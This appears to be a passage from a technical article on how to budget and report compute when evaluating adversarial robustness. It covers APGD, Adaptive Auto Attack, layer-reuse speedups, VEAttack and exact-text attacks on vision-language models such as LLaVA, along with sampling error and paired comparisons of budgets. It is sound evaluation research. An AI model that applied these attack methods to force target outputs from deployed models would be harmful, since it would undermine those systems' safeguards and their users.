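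The proof doesn't carry over to APGD, because momentum makes the next point depend on the previous point as well as the current one. So APGD can return to an earlier point from a different direction and then go somewhere new. If two consecutive points both recur with the same step size, the search repeats itself, but halving the step size at the next checkpoint can break the loop. A repeated pair would prove that the run is stuck only if it occurred after the last checkpoint, when 1% of the budget remains.

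### Moving iterations to where they help

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3), a 2022 method, divides a fixed total of iterations unevenly among the test images. It stops attacking images that look hard to break and reassigns their iterations to others. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the evaluator counts every abandoned image as correctly classified. However, some images break late, as in the exact-text attacks, and a rule based on early results could abandon them too soon.

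Hou and colleagues instead save computation within each iteration, since much of the work in later iterations recomputes almost the same numbers. They measured how much each layer's output changes from one attack step to the next in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The changes shrank quickly over the run, at different rates in different layers, and were smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

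For a linear layer A with input a(t) at iteration t, the output o(t) can be written as

o(t) = A(a(t) − a(t−1)) + o(t−1)

If the input has hardly changed, the first term is close to zero and the previous output is a good approximation. Hou and colleagues recompute a layer only when the relative change exceeds a threshold ρ. Otherwise they reuse the old output. A reused output no longer depends on the current image, which would cut off the gradient, so they add a substitute gradient for the backward pass.

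Hou and colleagues justify the approach by treating whether to run each layer in each iteration as a separate choice. Ending an attack after S iterations is one possible schedule, in which every layer runs up to iteration S and none runs afterwards. The best schedule overall is therefore at least as good as the best schedule of this kind, and may be better, but this doesn't show that a simple threshold finds it. With 18 layers and 100 iterations there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ schedules, far too many to search. The evidence for the threshold is experimental. They report stronger attacks than existing methods with the same amount of computation, and adversarial training of similar quality with 30% of the original computation.

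The loss and gradient are only approximate, but an evaluator can keep the robust accuracy valid by testing the final image on the unmodified model. APGD would need more care than PGD because its rules for halving the step size compare losses from consecutive iterations, and an approximation error larger than the true change would produce false rises and falls. APGD's first steps also change pixel values by large amounts, so most of the saving in computation would have to come after it has reduced the step size.

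VEAttack attacks only the image encoder, pushing the encoder's output away from that for the original image, and never computes a gradient through the language model. At 100 iterations, it took a third of the estimated time for APGD on COCO. It lowered the caption score to 7.1, compared with 13.1 for APGD, but it was weaker on questions about text in images, where accuracy was 10.1% under VEAttack and 8.1% under APGD. The sequence of attacks that Schlarmann and Hein proposed in 2023 was stronger than both, lowering the caption score to 3.1 and accuracy to 0.0%, and took an estimated 41.9 hours on COCO. A faster attack on the encoder can therefore replace a single APGD run for some purposes, but not a thorough evaluation.

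### More images or more iterations?

The simplest way to save computation is to attack fewer images, which makes the result less precise. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Robust accuracy | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | ±6.8 | ±3.0 | ±2.2 | ±0.7 |
| 45% | ±9.8 | ±4.4 | ±3.1 | ±1.0 |
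| 70% | ±9.0 | ±4.0 | ±2.8 | ±0.9 |

The margins, in percentage points, show how well the result applies to other images from the same source. The formula is approximate for small counts. For 14 survivors out of 100, the more accurate Wilson interval runs from 8.5% to 22.1%.

With a budget of 100,000 gradient evaluations per run, an evaluator can use 100 iterations on 1,000 images or 1,000 iterations on 100 images. On the broken Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, a tenfold longer APGD run lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points. If the longer run lowers it by the same amount here, to 14%, the short run on 1,000 images overstates robustness by 1.5 points and has a standard error of 1.1 points, for a typical total error of about 1.9 points. The long run on 100 images has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the evaluator should choose more images.

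When the number of iterations matters a great deal, it is better to use the compute for more iterations than for more images. In the exact-text attacks on LLaVA at ε = 2/255, no number of extra images would have made up for stopping at 500 iterations. A small pilot test at two iteration budgets can show whether the extra iterations matter this much.

Sampling also makes small differences from published results harder to interpret. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes its half-point excess over the leaderboard to the shorter attack, which leaves some borderline images correctly classified. But the paper used only 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, and at a robust accuracy of 70%, the choice of images alone can move the result about 1.6 points away from the full-test-set figure. Because the paper used the same images for every model, the choice could also push all the results in the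 same direction.

When an attack never succeeds, the margin formula misleadingly gives zero. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is then about 3/n, where n is the number of trials. Schlarmann and colleagues' attack failed in all 150 trials on each robust encoder at ε = 2/255, so the upper limit on its success rate is about 2%. With 75 trials, all failures, the limit would be about 4%. These limits assume independent trials, but the 150 trials share six texts, a small sample of what an attacker might want the model to output.

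### Comparing two budgets on the same images

An evaluator who wants to know how much a longer run gains should use the same images for both budgets. Some images are easy and others hard, and with separate samples one budget may happen to get the easier set. With the same images, this variation cancels out, and only the images with different outcomes matter. Let b be the number that only the longer run breaks and c the number that only the shorter run breaks. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

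√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the shorter run leaves 155 of 1,000 images correctly classified and the longer one leaves 140. The longer run breaks b = 18 images that the shorter one missed, and misses c = 3 that the shorter one broke. The gain is 1.5 points, with a margin of ±0.9. Two separate samples of 1,000 images with the same accuracies would give a margin of ±3.1, too wide to show that the longer run helped. If c is above zero, as it can be with APGD, the evaluator can count an image as broken if either run succeeded. Here that leaves 137 images, a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than either run gives alone.

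Paired comparisons are still unreliable when the sample is very small. If the longer run breaks every image that the shorter one breaks, plus two more out of 100, the gain is real for those two images but is weak evidence about others. Even if neither budget were better, two such differences would favor the same budget half the time.

An evaluator can save compute by attacking every image with a short run and then giving a long run only to a random sample of the survivors. Suppose 4,500 of 10,000 images survive 100 iterations, and 1,000 iterations break ten of 500 randomly chosen survivors. At that 2% rate, a long run on all survivors would lower robust accuracy by about 0.9 points, with a margin of roughly ±0.55 points. The long runs take at most 500,000 evaluations instead of 4.5 million. The resulting robust accuracy is an estimate, not an upper bound, because the evaluator has found adversarial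 examples for only ten of the estimated 90 additional images.

### Reporting a budget

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the attack and to judge whether more computation would change the result:

- **Iterations per run, N.** This needs to be distinct from the total over all runs. Doldo and colleagues describe their APGD attack as having 500 iterations with five random restarts, which could mean 500 or 2,500 in total.
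- **Initial step size, η(0).** The library and its version belong here too, since defaults and rounding rules differ.
- **Runs per image.** Random restarts and target classes need separate counts.
- **Loss.** If an attack uses several losses, the result for each one can reveal a failed search.
- **Images.** The report should give their number, how the evaluator chose them, and whether every model faced the same ones.
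- **EoT samples and numerical precision**, where they apply.

The most useful addition is the robust accuracy at two or more values of N, from separate APGD runs on the same images, together with b and c, the counts of images that only one of the two runs broke. For example, an evaluator might test 1,000 images and report 45.2% at N = 100 and 44.9% at N = 1,000, with five images that only the longer run broke and two that only the shorter run broke. Readers can then calculate that the longer run lowers robust accuracy by 0.3 points, with a margin of about ±0.5, and that robust accuracy is 44.7% if an image counts as broken when either run succeeds.
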